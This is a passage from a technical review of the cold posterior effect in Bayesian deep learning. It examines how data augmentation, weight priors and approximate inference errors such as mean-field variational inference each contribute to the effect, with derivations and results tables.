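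which lies between $1/B$ and 1. With 100 copies and $s^2=\sigma^2$, for example, $T_B$ is 50.5 and $T$ is 0.505. The 100 copies of each observation then count as about two independent ones.

As the number of copies grows, $T$ approaches $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+s^2)$, the correlation between two copies of the same observation. For regression, Bachmann and colleagues derive a similar correlation between the errors of two copies,

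$$\frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2+\mathrm{Var}(\delta)},$$

where $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the label noise and $\delta$ is the change in the true function's output when augmentation alters the input. If the function is perfectly invariant, meaning that its output does not change at all, the correlation is 1 and no cooling is needed. If the labels are very clean, even small changes in output make the errors nearly independent, which suggests that augmentation and clean labels may reinforce each other.

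The formula gives the coldest reported temperatures only under extreme conditions. For a correlation of 0.001, the variance of $\delta$ would have to be 999 times the label noise. Bachmann and colleagues also prove that at intermediate correlations, no single temperature reproduces the correct regression likelihood exactly. The calculation therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

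Bachmann and colleagues tested the prediction that more invariant networks need less cooling. They compared an ordinary ResNet-20 with one that had about the same number of parameters but used group convolutions, layers designed to respond consistently when an image is flipped or rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees. The two networks had similar best temperatures when the data were augmented with only crops and flips. Adding these rotations lowered the best temperature considerably for the ordinary network but barely changed it for the network with group convolutions.

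They then made a smaller convolutional network almost completely invariant by removing strides, which skip pixels and break the symmetry. With 150 fixed alterations, all flips and 90-degree rotations, the network predicted almost as well under ordinary Bayes ($T=1$ on the usual scale) as at its best temperature. Adding random 10-degree rotations, to which the network was not invariant, moved the best temperature away from 1 again.

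Another experiment compared likelihood tempering with a cold posterior for an augmented ResNet-20. Both had the same best temperature, so sharpening the likelihood alone was enough. In the rotation tests, changing the network's symmetry shifted the best temperature as predicted. Together, these results are the strongest evidence that augmentation acts through the weight of the likelihood.

### Cooling without augmentation

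For ResNets on CIFAR-10 sampled with stochastic-gradient MCMC, augmentation accounts for most of the effect. It cannot explain the benefit that Wenzel and colleagues found in their text classifier, but that case is less certain because Izmailov and colleagues could not reproduce the poor result at $T=1$. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that curation, augmentation and the prior can each produce the effect alone. Cheng and colleagues also found a strong benefit from cooling in mean-field variational inference without augmentation.

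## Priors over weights

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the Gaussian prior on the weights was at least partly responsible for the cold posterior effect. Arbel and colleagues note that there is no theoretical reason to prefer this prior for neural networks, and that researchers use it by default because its mathematics is well understood. It is also hard to judge, because individual weights have no clear meaning. Users can judge the prior over functions, which describes the predictions of networks drawn from the prior, but the weight prior determines these predictions only indirectly.

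### From weights to functions

Suppose the last layer of a cat-or-dog classifier has 64 inputs, all equal to 1, and every weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Each class score is the sum of 64 weights, so its variance is 64, and the difference between the two scores has variance 128. The classifier is more than 99% confident when this difference is larger than $\log 99\approx4.6$ in either direction, which happens in 68% of draws from the prior, compared with 0.1% if the weights have variance 1/64. A seemingly harmless variance of 1 therefore implies that the network is probably almost certain of its answer before it has seen any data.

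Depth has another unintended consequence. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. Consider very wide ReLU layers with independent Gaussian weights and no biases, the constants that a network adds to each unit's input. Let $c$ be the correlation, across draws from the prior, between a unit's inputs for two different images. One layer later, the correlation is

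$$c'=\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\,(\pi-\arccos c)}{\pi},$$

which follows from a covariance formula that Arbel and colleagues credit to Cho and Saul (2009). The correlation rises with every layer. The table starts from two unrelated images and gives the probability that a two-class network drawn from the prior puts both in the same class.

| Hidden layers | Correlation between the scores | Probability of the same class |
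|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

A deep network drawn from this prior therefore tends to produce similar outputs for all images. The formula does not contain the prior variance, so rescaling the weights does not lower the correlation. Random biases raise it even higher, because they add the same amount for every image.

### Drawing a ResNet-20 from its prior

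Wenzel and colleagues looked for such behaviour in their image classifier. They drew ResNet-20 networks from the standard Gaussian prior, ran each on the CIFAR-10 training images and averaged its class probabilities over all the images. Each network put most of its probability on the same few classes for nearly every image. These classes differed between networks, so the class probabilities averaged over 100 networks were close to uniform.

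Wenzel and colleagues then tried a scaling rule that He and colleagues (2015) had devised for initialising weights in ordinary training. It sets the prior variance of a weight to $2/b$, where $b$ is the number of inputs to the unit. The networks still gave nearly all images the same classes, even after they reduced the standard deviation of the biases to $10^{-6}$. The correlation formula may explain this, although it does not cover ResNet-20's skip connections and batch normalisation.

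These draws show that the prior poorly describes anyone's beliefs about image classifiers, but they are weak evidence about the posterior. A network that assigns every CIFAR-10 image to one class is right about 10% of the time, so it has almost no posterior probability given the 50,000 training labels. Predictions depend on how the prior divides its probability among networks that fit the labels reasonably well, and 100 random draws are very unlikely to include such a network.

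### Changing the variance and the amount of data

In a more direct test, Wenzel and colleagues changed the prior for ResNet-20 and sampled the posterior again, using prior variances from 0.001 to 10. The best temperature was well below 1 for every variance, and with a variance of 0.001 the predictions were poor at all temperatures. The effect also persisted under the scaling rule of He and colleagues, which made predictions worse overall.

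Reducing the prior variance at $T=1$ narrows the prior, as cooling does, but leaves the likelihood unchanged. None of the smaller variances made $T=1$ the best temperature, which suggests that narrowing the prior is not enough to remove the cold posterior effect. However, these runs used data augmentation, which can itself cause the effect. The scan also left out the text classifier, for which Izmailov and colleagues' HMC runs suggest a narrower Gaussian may be enough.

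Wenzel and colleagues also varied the number of training examples $n$. The posterior energy includes one log-likelihood term per example but only one log prior, so a bad prior should harm predictions most when $n$ is small. They compared the posterior predictive at $T=1$ with an approximate MAP estimate, a single network trained with SGD on the same posterior energy.

On film reviews, the posterior predictive's accuracy and log-loss worsened quickly as $n$ fell, and they worsened more than the SGD network's, as one would expect from a bad prior. On CIFAR-10 they worsened only gradually, while the SGD network's log-loss rose sharply. Wenzel and colleagues called the results inconclusive but thought they "somewhat implicate the prior". The CIFAR-10 result is weak support for that view, since averaging under the suspect prior worked better than optimisation when $n$ was small, where the prior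 has the most influence.

### Weights of trained networks

Changing the variance keeps the Gaussian shape. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, looked for better shapes by examining the weights of networks that SGD had trained without any prior. They used three types of network:

- a fully connected network, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, with three layers and 100 units per hidden layer, trained on MNIST
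- a small convolutional network, which slides filters of 3 by 3 weights across the image, also trained on MNIST
- a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10.

In the two smaller networks, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, so very large values were more common. A Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially with the size of the weight, fitted them reasonably well. In the ResNet, early layers had somewhat heavy tails and later ones were close to Gaussian. Weights within a convolutional filter were also correlated, especially those for neighbouring pixels, and in the ResNet these correlations grew stronger in later layers. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that a filter responding to a small area has a few large weights there and many near zero elsewhere, which would produce heavy tails.

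In practice, the priors differ in how strongly they penalize large weights. The table shows how far the log prior density drops from its value at a weight of zero, for three priors with the same standard deviation. The Student-t is another heavy-tailed distribution, here with three degrees of freedom, as Fortuin and colleagues used.

| Size of the weight | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
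| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 standard deviations | 12.5 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| 10 standard deviations | 50 | 14.1 | 9.2 |

A heavy-tailed prior therefore penalizes a few very large weights only slightly, as long as most of the others are small.

For convolutional networks, Fortuin and colleagues also built a Gaussian prior in which the covariance of two weights in the same filter is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between them in pixels. The correlation is 0.37 between adjacent weights and 0.06 between weights in opposite corners.

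This approach uses data to choose the prior, which a strict Bayesian would avoid. Fortuin and colleagues reply that they took only the general shape of the distributions and did not fit the prior's parameters. The observed shape may also partly reflect the training method rather than the task, because earlier work they cite found that SGD itself can produce heavy-tailed weights.

### Which networks lost the effect

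Fortuin and colleagues sampled the posteriors with stochastic-gradient MCMC. For each combination of network, data, prior and temperature, they ran five chains of 2,700 epochs and kept 250 samples from each. They applied the temperature to both the likelihood and the prior.

| Network and data | Gaussian prior | Heavy-tailed priors | Correlated Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Effect present | Effect gone or reversed, better predictions at T = 1 | Not tested |
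| Convolutional, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Effect present | No effect, but worse predictions when cold | Effect largely unchanged, slightly better predictions |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | Effect present | Effect reduced, but worse predictions | Effect stronger, better predictions |

The fully connected networks are the best evidence that the prior can cause the effect. Heavy-tailed priors considerably improved accuracy and log-loss at $T=1$. With these priors, $T=1$ was also about the best temperature, since raising it made predictions worse. The pattern held for networks with two to four layers, for other activation functions, and for prior variances four times larger or smaller. The chains also mixed well, with $\hat R$ for the loss no higher than 1.007.

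In the small convolutional networks, the effect disappeared under the heavy-tailed priors, but only because cooling made their predictions worse. All the priors gave similar predictions at $T=1$, and cooling improved predictions under the Gaussian priors. A very cold posterior lies close to a MAP estimate, so comparing the priors at low temperatures mostly compares different penalties on the weights. This comparison shows that the heavy-tailed penalties work less well for these networks, but it does not show that the Gaussian prior was harming the posterior at $T=1$.

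The ResNet results are harder to explain by a bad prior. The correlated prior matched the trained weights better and improved predictions, but it helped much more at low temperatures. The gap between $T=1$ and the best temperature therefore grew. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that very cold ResNets overfit and that the correlated prior limits this. When they removed data augmentation, the effect almost disappeared. They conclude that a bad prior can cause the effect in fully connected networks, and that a misspecified likelihood or data augmentation may be responsible in large image models. They could not rule out that an untested prior would remove the effect there too. The ResNet chains also mixed less well, with $\hat R$ for the loss between 1.05 and 1.13.

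The effect was also absent from regression on nine small data sets, where $T=1$ gave the lowest squared error and no prior was consistently best. The sampling chains mixed badly, with $\hat R$ between 1.5 and 2.5, so the result is more reliable as evidence about the sampler's output than about the true posterior.

Theory offers some support for heavy-tailed priors, but not at the temperatures below 1 that define cold posteriors. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) proves that, under such priors, the posterior concentrates around the true function at the best possible worst-case rate when the likelihood is raised to a power below 1, which corresponds to $T$ above 1.

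### Deep Q-learning

If the prior matters most when data are scarce, deep Q-learning should be a good place to look for its influence, because the program starts with no data. In this method, a network estimates the total future reward of each possible action in a game. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) uses a Bayesian version that samples a network from the posterior, plays the moves that network rates highest for a while, and then samples another. Uncertainty makes the program try different moves, so a posterior that is too narrow could stop it from discovering good ones.

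Lower temperatures scored higher on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, in tests at temperatures of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with 50 runs per setting. This was true even on Breakout, the game on which the learning rate and the widths of the prior and likelihood had been tuned for $T=1$. On Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration, an ensemble of MAP estimates also did better than the posterior at $T=1$.

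As in the classifiers, the trained weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and were close to a Laplace distribution. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation raised the scores at $T=1$ without retuning. The researchers then fitted a flexible distribution with 11 parameters to the weights of each layer, using networks trained on tasks other than MinAtar. This learned prior raised the scores again and almost closed the gap between $T=1$ and $T=0$ in the games Space Invaders, Freeway and Asterix. The choice of prior made little difference at $T=0$, so the gap narrowed because the posterior at $T=1$ improved, as in the fully connected classifiers.

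The likelihood was also wrong, because it assumed that temporal-difference errors are Gaussian. Such an error is the difference between the network's estimate for a move and the sum of the reward received and the network's discounted estimate for the next position. A statistical test rejected the Gaussian distribution in all 19 environments. Van der Vaart and colleagues therefore fitted a likelihood to the errors of an already trained program in each MinAtar game. With this likelihood and the learned prior, $T=1$ scored higher than $T=0$ in every game except Asterix, where the program learned nothing. But both temperatures scored much lower than with the learned prior alone. The fitted likelihood had a sharp peak, which probably made optimisation difficult, so this reversal is poor evidence that the correct likelihood removes the effect.

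Game scores also measure something different from test log-loss, because the temperature changes which moves the program tries and therefore which data it collects. A colder posterior could score higher by playing more consistently, even if its predictions were no better.

### Does more data make the prior irrelevant?

A common reply to worries about priors is that enough data will overwhelm them. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes this precise under certain regularity conditions, which in the standard version include a fixed number of parameters, all determined by the data. *Priors Matter* also cites a 2024 proof by McLatchie and colleagues that tempering does not affect predictive performance under certain conditions, including a large sample.

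Neural networks usually violate these conditions. In the earlier model with two weights, each observation is their sum plus noise of variance 1. After 10,000 observations, the variance of the sum has dropped from 2 to 0.0001, and the prior hardly affects it. The variance of the difference is still 2, and no amount of data of the same kind would change it. It would be 8 if we had chosen a prior variance of 4 for each weight instead of 1.

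The log prior is a sum over all the network's weights, so the prior is not negligible even with a full benchmark data set. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 parameters, so the sum of $\theta^2/2$ is about 135,000 for a typical draw from the standard Gaussian prior. This is similar in size to the negative log-likelihood of a model that gives every class a probability of 1/10 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which is $50{,}000\times\log 10$, or about 115,000. The prior term would be larger in a network with more parameters trained on the same images.

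A parameter count nevertheless exaggerates the prior's effect on predictions. Many combinations of weights that the data do not constrain, such as those that only relabel hidden units, do not change any prediction. Others matter only for inputs unlike the training images. The count therefore shows only that the prior can affect predictions, and experiments are needed to test whether it does. It did in the case of Marek and colleagues' DirClip prior, which at $T=1$ nearly matched the accuracy of a cold posterior, but DirClip acts directly on the network's predictions.

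How much the choice of prior on individual weights matters also depends on how one computes the posterior. Arbel and colleagues point out that approximations can weaken the prior's influence. When Fortuin and colleagues repeated their ResNet experiment with mean-field variational inference, all the priors performed about equally. Cheng and colleagues found the same for simple prior families across several approximations that take little compute.

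## Errors of approximate inference

A cold posterior effect can arise even when the prior and likelihood are both correct. If an approximate posterior makes predictions for typical test inputs too uncertain, cooling brings them closer to those of exact Bayesian inference.

The clearest example is mean-field variational inference. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, by Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, shows that in linear regression the method is underconfident about predictions for inputs that resemble the training data. Statisticians usually describe it as overconfident, however, because it understates the variance of the parameters.

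### Two correlated weights

Take the earlier model with two weights, each with a Gaussian prior of variance 1. Suppose that we now observe their sum ten times instead of once, each time with noise of variance 1. The posterior is Gaussian, and its precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance matrix) is

$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+10\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}11&10\\10&11\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Lambda^{-1}=\frac1{21}\begin{pmatrix}11&-10\\-10&11\end{pmatrix}.$$

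Each weight has a posterior variance of 11/21, or 0.524, and their covariance is −0.476. If one weight is higher than its average, the other is usually lower by almost the same amount, so the deviations largely cancel in the sum.

Mean-field inference cannot represent this cancellation. It chooses a separate variance $d_p$ for each weight, and the part of the KL divergence that depends on these variances is

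$$\frac12\sum_p\big(\Lambda_{pp}\,d_p-\log d_p\big).$$

The minimum is at $d_p=1/\Lambda_{pp}$, which is 1/11 for both weights. This is the variance each weight would have if we knew the other exactly. The approximate mean equals the exact one, so only the uncertainty is wrong. The prediction for an input $(x_1,x_2)$ is $x_1w_1+x_2w_2$, and its variance, excluding observation noise, is as follows.

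| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Temperature that restores the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), like the training data | 0.095 | 0.182 | 11/21, about 0.52 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2 | 0.182 | 11 |

A cold posterior multiplies every variance by $T$ and leaves the mean unchanged, so $T=11/21$ gives exactly the right prediction at (1, 1). At (1, −1) the approximation is already far too confident, and cooling reduces its variance further.

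Likelihood tempering with $T=1/2$ can also correct the variance at (1, 1), but it moves the mean. If the ten observations average 2, the exact posterior mean of the sum is 1.905, and the tempered mean is 1.951. Odgers and colleagues therefore prefer a cold posterior for matching the exact posterior of a correct model. If the cold posterior effect had another of the proposed causes, such as a wrong likelihood, they would generally use likelihood tempering.

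### The general result for linear regression

The main theorem of Odgers and colleagues covers any number of weights $P$ and any set of $N$ training inputs, provided that every weight has the same prior variance $v$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is known. Write $\Sigma$ for the exact posterior covariance and $S$ for the mean-field one. The precision matrix is

$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X+\frac1v I,$$

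where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. The average predictive variance over the training inputs is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $X^\top XS/N$ under the approximation and of $X^\top X\Sigma/N$ under the exact posterior. Since $d_p=1/\Lambda_{pp}$, the trace of $\Lambda S$ is $P$, the same as that of $\Lambda\Sigma$. Substituting for $X^\top X$ and subtracting gives

$$\text{mean-field average}-\text{exact average}=\frac{\sigma^2}{Nv}\big(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma-\operatorname{tr}S\big)\;\ge\;0.$$

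The difference cannot be negative because the mean-field variance of a weight never exceeds its exact variance. In the example, the difference is $(1.048-0.182)/10=0.087$, which matches the gap between 0.182 and 0.095. The variance that the approximation removes from the weights thus determines how much variance it adds to predictions at the training inputs.

The result holds on average for test inputs with the same covariance as the training inputs. If test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the inequality reverses and mean-field inference is overconfident on average. Odgers and colleagues prove that the ratio of the mean-field variance to the exact variance always averages 1 over the principal axes of the exact posterior, so the two errors balance in this sense too. In the example the ratios are 21/11 and 1/11.

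### More weights, same information

This balance can leave a very large error in one direction if the model has many weights. Suppose all the training inputs lie along one direction that involves every weight equally. For an input of length 1, the exact variance along this direction is 1/21, as in the two-weight example, and it stays at its prior value of 1 in all other directions. With $P$ weights, the mean-field variance is $1/(1+20/P)$ in every direction. The last column of the table gives the increase in expected log-loss at $T=1$ compared with the exact posterior, for new observations with noise variance 1.

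| Weights | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Matching temperature | Extra log-loss at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.091 | 0.52 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.333 | 0.14 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.833 | 0.057 | 0.066 |
| 1,024 | 0.048 | 0.981 | 0.049 | 0.083 |

With 1,024 weights, the approximation gives almost no information about the correct level of uncertainty. The penalty for using the MAP estimate, which ignores parameter uncertainty, would be only about 0.0005. Cooling too much is therefore much less harmful here than not cooling at all.

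Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field variance converges to the prior variance as the number of weights grows. Their proof holds the exact posterior variance along the data direction fixed, which requires the norm of the inputs to stay roughly constant. If the size of each coordinate stayed constant instead, the norm would grow, the data would provide as much information about each weight as before, and the mean-field variance would stay below the prior variance.

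Simulations with 2 and 1,024 weights, averaged over 10,000 repetitions, showed the same pattern. For test inputs along the data direction, the log-loss was lowest at a temperature below 1, and this temperature was much lower with 1,024 weights than with 2. For inputs at right angles to that direction, the best temperature was above 1 with 2 weights and close to 1 with 1,024.

Odgers and colleagues then fitted curves with sums of bell-shaped functions, which is linear regression on transformed inputs. With 16 functions, the mean-field uncertainty was close to the exact uncertainty. With 1,024, the exact predictions hardly changed, but the mean-field error bars became far too wide.

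They used 500 such functions on real regression data from the UCI repository, a public collection, and looked for the temperature at which the mean-field predictions came closest to the exact ones. They sorted the data by one feature and held out part of it as unfamiliar test inputs. Across 15 random splits and several measures of distance, the best temperature was below 1 for training inputs and similar test inputs. It was always higher for the unfamiliar inputs, and often above 1.

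These experiments measure agreement with exact inference. They show that approximation error is enough to produce the effect, but not how much it contributes in neural networks. The paper's only check on networks is a small one on one-dimensional data, in which a network with 512 units per layer had wider error bars than one with 16. There was no exact posterior to compare these error bars with.

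### Why wide networks revert to the prior

Mean-field inference at least gets the mean right in linear regression, but in a wide network it can get the mean wrong too. A network with one input and $M$ linear hidden units shows why. Each unit has an input weight $a_m$ with prior variance 1 and an output weight $b_m$ with prior variance $1/M$. The network computes a straight line through the origin with slope $\sum_m a_mb_m$, which has mean 0 and variance 1 under the prior.

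Suppose 100 observations with noise variance 1 have a least-squares slope of 1, and the inputs have a mean square of 1. For a very wide network, the exact posterior of the slope has mean 0.990 and variance 0.0099.

Because $a_m$ and $b_m$ are independent in a mean-field approximation, the average slope is the sum of the products of their means. To produce a slope of $w$, at least one unit must have non-zero means for both weights. The resulting increase in the KL term is at least

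$$\min_{ab=w}\tfrac12\big(a^2+Mb^2\big)=\sqrt M\,|w|.$$

The improvement in fit is at most $100\,|w|$. With 10,000 or more hidden units, the penalty for any nonzero slope is therefore larger than the improvement, and the best mean-field approximation has an average slope of zero. Its variance is about 0.98 with 10,000 units, and the 100 observations have almost no effect on the predictions.

The exact posterior avoids this penalty through correlations between $a_m$ and $b_m$. If the correlation is 0.01 in each of 10,000 units, the average slope is 1 even though every weight has mean zero. These correlations add only about 0.5 to the KL divergence, compared with 100 for the mean-field solution.

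Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove a general version for networks of any depth. They assume a Gaussian likelihood and an odd activation function, such as tanh, for which changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output. For one hidden layer, $d$ inputs and no output bias, their argument shows that the average prediction satisfies

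$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]\big|\;\le\;\frac{2}{\sqrt M}\Big(1+\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The best approximation must score at least as well as the prior, which has a KL divergence of zero, so the approximation's KL divergence cannot exceed its improvement in fit over the prior. That improvement has an upper bound that does not depend on the width $M$. As $M$ grows, the average prediction shrinks to zero, and the whole predictive distribution converges to the prior's.

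The theorem does not extend to ReLU networks. Their hidden units have positive averages under the prior, so small positive means on the output weights can change the average prediction while keeping the approximation close to the prior. Coker and colleagues construct data on which a very wide ReLU network does learn. In their regression experiments, however, wider networks fitted the data worse with both tanh and ReLU units. Their numerical bounds are too loose to be useful for networks of ordinary width, but the collapse can happen at much smaller widths than those at which the bounds become useful. With two training points at −1 and 1, the average predictions of tanh networks with more than about 1,000 units were within about 0.01 of the prior's.

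*Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Trippe and Turner, 2018) had already reported a related symptom. Mean-field posteriors can concentrate tightly around zero for many output weights, even when there is too little data to justify that certainty. This effectively removes hidden units and makes the network underfit.

### How fast the temperature must fall

Likelihood tempering multiplies the KL term by $T$, so a low enough temperature should stop the collapse. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) calculates how low the temperature must be for linear networks with one hidden layer. It sets $T=\tau/M^c$ for positive constants $\tau$ and $c$, and compares the resulting predictions with those of the exact posterior at $T=1$.

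| Exponent | Average prediction in the limit | Variance in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| c below 1/2 | Prior | Prior |
| c = 1/2 | From prior towards least squares, depending on τ | Prior |
| c between 1/2 and 1 | Least squares | Prior |
| c = 1 | Least squares | Between zero and prior, depending on τ |
| c above 1 | Least squares | Zero |

The one-input example explains the two thresholds. With tempering, a slope of $w$ incurs a penalty of $T\sqrt M\,|w|$ and still improves the fit by at most $100\,|w|$, so the average can move only if $T$ is below $100/\sqrt M$. The variance comes from all $M$ units together, and the data affect each unit only through the ratio $100/(MT)$. This ratio tends to zero as $M$ grows unless $T$ falls at least as fast as $1/M$.

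A suitable $\tau$ recovers the exact mean at $c=1/2$, and another recovers the exact variance at $c=1$, but no single schedule of this form recovers both. Once the schedule starts to change the variance, the average has already moved past the exact posterior mean to the least-squares prediction.

This matters more when the data are weak. In the one-input example, the schedule that recovers the variance, about $T=1.1/M$, gives an average slope of 1 instead of 0.990, an error of only a tenth of a posterior standard deviation. Zhang and Randrianarisoa simulated a harder case with 40 observations, two inputs and a noise variance of 20. At their test input, the exact mean was 1.026 and the least-squares prediction was 2.051, a gap of two posterior standard deviations.

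The simulation also converges slowly to some of these limits. At $c=0.95$ the variance should return to its prior value of 0.5 as width grows, but it first fell to 0.29 at a width of about 1,000 and had risen only to 0.356 at a width of 268 million. For practical networks, the constants may matter as much as the exponent.

The theorem concerns the best possible mean-field approximation in a shallow linear network, and training may not find that approximation. Zhang and Randrianarisoa do not determine whether cold posteriors could recover both quantities.

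### Weighting the likelihood by the number of parameters

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, found the same collapse of the variance in random-feature regression. This model passes the inputs through $D$ fixed random functions and learns only the weights on their outputs. They approximated the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same variance for every weight. With a prior variance of 1, $N$ training points and functions of typical size 1, the best choice is approximately

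$$\frac{D}{D+N/\sigma^2}.$$

For 20 training points and a noise variance of 0.01, this variance is 0.34 with 1,024 features and 0.998 with a million. Harvey and colleagues propose multiplying the log-likelihood by $D/N$, which is likelihood tempering at $T=N/D$. In this example, that makes the variance about 0.01 for any number of features.

They applied the same rule when fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Because the network has more than a million parameters, the rule sets $T$ below 0.001. Test accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 28.6% for the standard objective. Predicting with the average weights alone was about as accurate as averaging over samples. This suggests that training with the standard objective produced poor average weights, not just too large a variance.

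The standard objective also did poorly on news articles without data augmentation, so augmentation cannot be the whole explanation. But the method learned the width of the prior at the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of temperature on a fixed posterior. Zhang and Randrianarisoa show that this rule corresponds to $c=1$ in their linear networks, where it gives the least-squares prediction. Its variance is too large if the number of observations is at least $(d+1)^2$.

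### Better results without cooling

If poor approximation causes the cold posterior effect, a better approximation should predict well at $T=1$. *Global inducing point variational posteriors for Bayesian neural networks* (Ober and Aitchison, 2020) tests a variational method that represents correlations within and between layers. The method learns a small set of artificial inputs, passes them through the network, and makes the weights of each layer depend on the result. The paper compares this method with a fully factorised approximation on CIFAR-10, using the same small ResNet and prior for both, without data augmentation or tempering.

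| Approximation | Accuracy | Test log-loss | Variational objective per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully factorised | 80.3% | 0.58 | 1.06 |
| Correlated | 86.7% | 0.40 | 0.68 |

This objective equals the KL divergence to the exact posterior plus a constant, so a difference of 0.38 nats per image over 50,000 images puts the correlated approximation about 19,000 nats closer to the exact posterior. Its better predictions are direct evidence that the factorised approximation understated how well the exact posterior predicts.

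A better approximation still improved accuracy under cooling. With data augmentation, a larger ResNet and a KL weight of 1/20, a factorised posterior reached 87.5% accuracy, while one with correlations only in the last layer reached 92.4%.

A mean-field posterior can also do well without an explicit temperature. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) introduced IVON, an optimiser that learns a mean and a variance for each weight with about as much computation as ordinary training. Its experiments normally left the likelihood at full strength ($T=1$).

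| Data and network | SGD accuracy | IVON accuracy | SGD log-loss | IVON log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.5% | 75.1% | 1.083 | 0.912 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.5% | 0.917 | 0.869 |

These results show that the collapse is not inevitable in large networks. One possible reason is that the prior is narrow, so reverting to it adds less noise to the predictions than reverting to a wide one would. Shen and colleagues set the prior through weight decay, so a decay of $\delta$ implies a prior variance of $1/(N\delta)$, which shrinks as the data set grows. With 50,000 images and a decay of 0.0001, for example, the variance would be 0.2. Another possible reason is that the theorems describe the global optimum of the objective, while training may settle on a different, good solution.

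### Samplers with large steps

Sampling methods can also exaggerate uncertainty. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, show that Langevin sampling with a constant step size generally overestimates the posterior covariance. For a single parameter with energy $U=a\theta^2/2$, the basic update with step size $\epsilon$ is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,a\theta+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,R,$$

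where $R$ is a standard Gaussian number. The samples settle at a variance of

$$\frac{1}{a\,(1-\epsilon a/4)},$$

while the exact value is $1/a$. At $\epsilon a=1$ the variance is a third too large. The relative error grows with $a$, so it is worst in the directions that the data constrain most. As with mean-field inference, lowering the temperature would partly compensate.

This error probably explains little of the original finding. Wenzel and colleagues reduced their step size to zero at the end of each cycle, and on small networks their sampler's results closely matched those of HMC.

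### Seven methods compared

Cheng and colleagues tested how much the effect depends on the approximate inference method in practical classifiers. They ran seven methods with Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with three random seeds per setting. They tempered the whole posterior rather than only the likelihood.

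Two of the methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, are forms of mean-field variational inference. A third is the linearised Laplace approximation, centred on the MAP estimate. The other four train a group of networks, called particles, that move towards high posterior density while repelling one another. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) and Wasserstein gradient descent (WGD) push the networks' weights apart, while the function-space versions of both push the networks' outputs apart.

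| Method | Benefit from cooling | Predictive performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, IVON | Strong | Weakest, even at the best temperatures |
| Linearised Laplace | Often strong, but varies with the measure | Good log-loss, poor calibration |
| SVGD, WGD | Little | Often as good as SGD or better |
| Function-space SVGD, WGD | Slight | Often as good as SGD or better |

The pattern was similar whichever prior they used.

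The results for the two mean-field methods fit the theory of Odgers and colleagues. The results for the Laplace approximation also fit, because Cheng and colleagues kept only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. In linear regression, inverting that diagonal gives exactly the mean-field variances, and therefore the same excess uncertainty at the training inputs.

The flat curves of the particle methods may only mean that these methods behave like an ensemble of MAP estimates. Changing the temperature does not move the posterior's peaks. If the repulsion between networks is weak, each network will settle near a peak, and the group will make almost the same predictions whether $T$ is 1 or $10^{-7}$. A weak response to temperature therefore does not show that these methods represent the ordinary posterior accurately.

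The tuning was also limited. For every combination of method, data set, prior and temperature, Cheng and colleagues searched 8 to 18 settings of the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size. They chose the setting with the best validation accuracy, which does not guarantee good probabilities. They attribute a spike in the Laplace method's log-loss and calibration error to selecting by accuracy. They also kept the width of each prior fixed, so the experiment compared the shapes of priors but not their scales.

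These limits may matter most for IVON, which was among the weakest methods here but beat SGD in Shen and colleagues' experiments. Cheng and colleagues did not tune IVON's initial curvature estimate, although Shen and colleagues found that too small a value could make training unstable and too large a value could hurt performance. The two groups also set the prior differently, so IVON's poor scores may partly reflect how Cheng and colleagues configured it, and not only the mean-field approximation.

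## Underfitting as the common condition

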